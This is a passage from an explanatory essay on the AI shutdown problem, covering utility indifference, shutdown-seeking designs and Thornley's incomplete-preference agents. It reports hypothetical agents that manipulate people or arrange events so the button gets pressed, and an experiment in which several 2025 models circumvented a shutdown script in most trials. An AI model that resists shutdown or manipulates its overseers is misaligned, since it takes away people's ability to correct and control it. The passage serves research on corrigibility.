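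The repair that they examine, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, has the agent calculate the balance for itself. After a press, the agent's utility is $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is the action it took before anyone had decided whether to press, and

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

When someone presses the button, the correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then always the same either way, so it won't give up any utility to make the press more or less likely. It also shuts down when the button is pressed, because the correction doesn't depend on what it does afterwards.

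But the correction also removes the agent's incentive to keep other machines under the button's control. Suppose the robot is writing software for a second pump, and it would lose 0.001 by making that pump obey the button. If the pump ignores the button, $U_S$ will be very low after a press, but the correction makes up the difference, so the robot won't accept even that small loss to keep the pump under control.

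The agent can also benefit by making sure the button gets pressed when things go badly. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. Suppose it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful after bad luck so that people would press it.

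Holtman claims that a modified design meets all five requirements, and proves this for universes without hostile forces that could break the safety mechanism. But he reports later finding an agent that met them all and was still less corrigible than one would like. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to construct goals that let an agent accept updates to them, and says the method can be applied to any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. It also reports a more hopeful idea from Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might produce agents that remain corrigible without anyone having written this into a utility function.

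Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's final goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue that if such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off and do no harm. They acknowledge that it would have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off, but think this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest. A pumping robot with this goal would stop as soon as it could reach its own switch, whether or not the town was empty.

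Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we should expect much resistance to shutdown from agents that care about human wishes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer running to stopping, but prefer stopping when someone asks it to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. This helps with the uncertain robot, but not with the litre-counter, whose objective gives no weight to requests.

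Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models released in 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the instructions also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An explicit condition therefore often works, but not always, and these models may have been unsure which instruction mattered more. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

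### Giving up completeness

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for the assumptions that make useful agents interfere with their off switches. One is the completeness axiom.

Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts for us, in either a short or a long run before shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs have the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs, so if it can influence the shutdown button, it will often have a reason to.

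Thornley's alternative relies on the difference between being indifferent and having no preference at all. If I am indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them makes me prefer it. If I can't compare a career in law with one in music, an extra hundred dollars a year as a lawyer may not make me prefer law. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose a robot stores 10 units of water a day and is equally likely to run for one day or two. On the first day, it can spend 1 unit of water to tamper with its off switch, which raises the chance of a second day to 0.9.

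| | Stored if it runs one day | Stored if it runs two days | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Tamper with it | 9 | 19 | 18 |

The litre-counter goes by the last column, so it tampers with the switch. Thornley's robot compares only runs of the same length. Tampering is worse for both one-day and two-day runs, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective, so it has no reason to change its behaviour when it has finished learning.

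Cullen, Garland and colleagues tried to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their method reduces an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, which teaches it to choose between lengths at random. Thorstad reports that in simple grid worlds where agents collect coins, the trained agents chose almost evenly between lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

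Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that always prolongs the game gets 100 coins, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. He compares the second agent's reasoning to that of a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he is jailed, he will be better off not having paid. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. An agent that ignores how its actions affect the length of its run will pass up some benefits, and whether that is acceptable depends on how likely it would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

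*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches and adds non-Archimedean utilities. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, which breaks the continuity axiom. If a robot ranked obeying a stop command above storing water in this way, no number of litres could give it a reason to disobey.

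Thornley's robot still has no reason to stop when the town is empty, because between runs of the same length it prefers the one with more water. It will keep pumping until someone switches it off, which may not happen for a long time if the operators left with everyone else.
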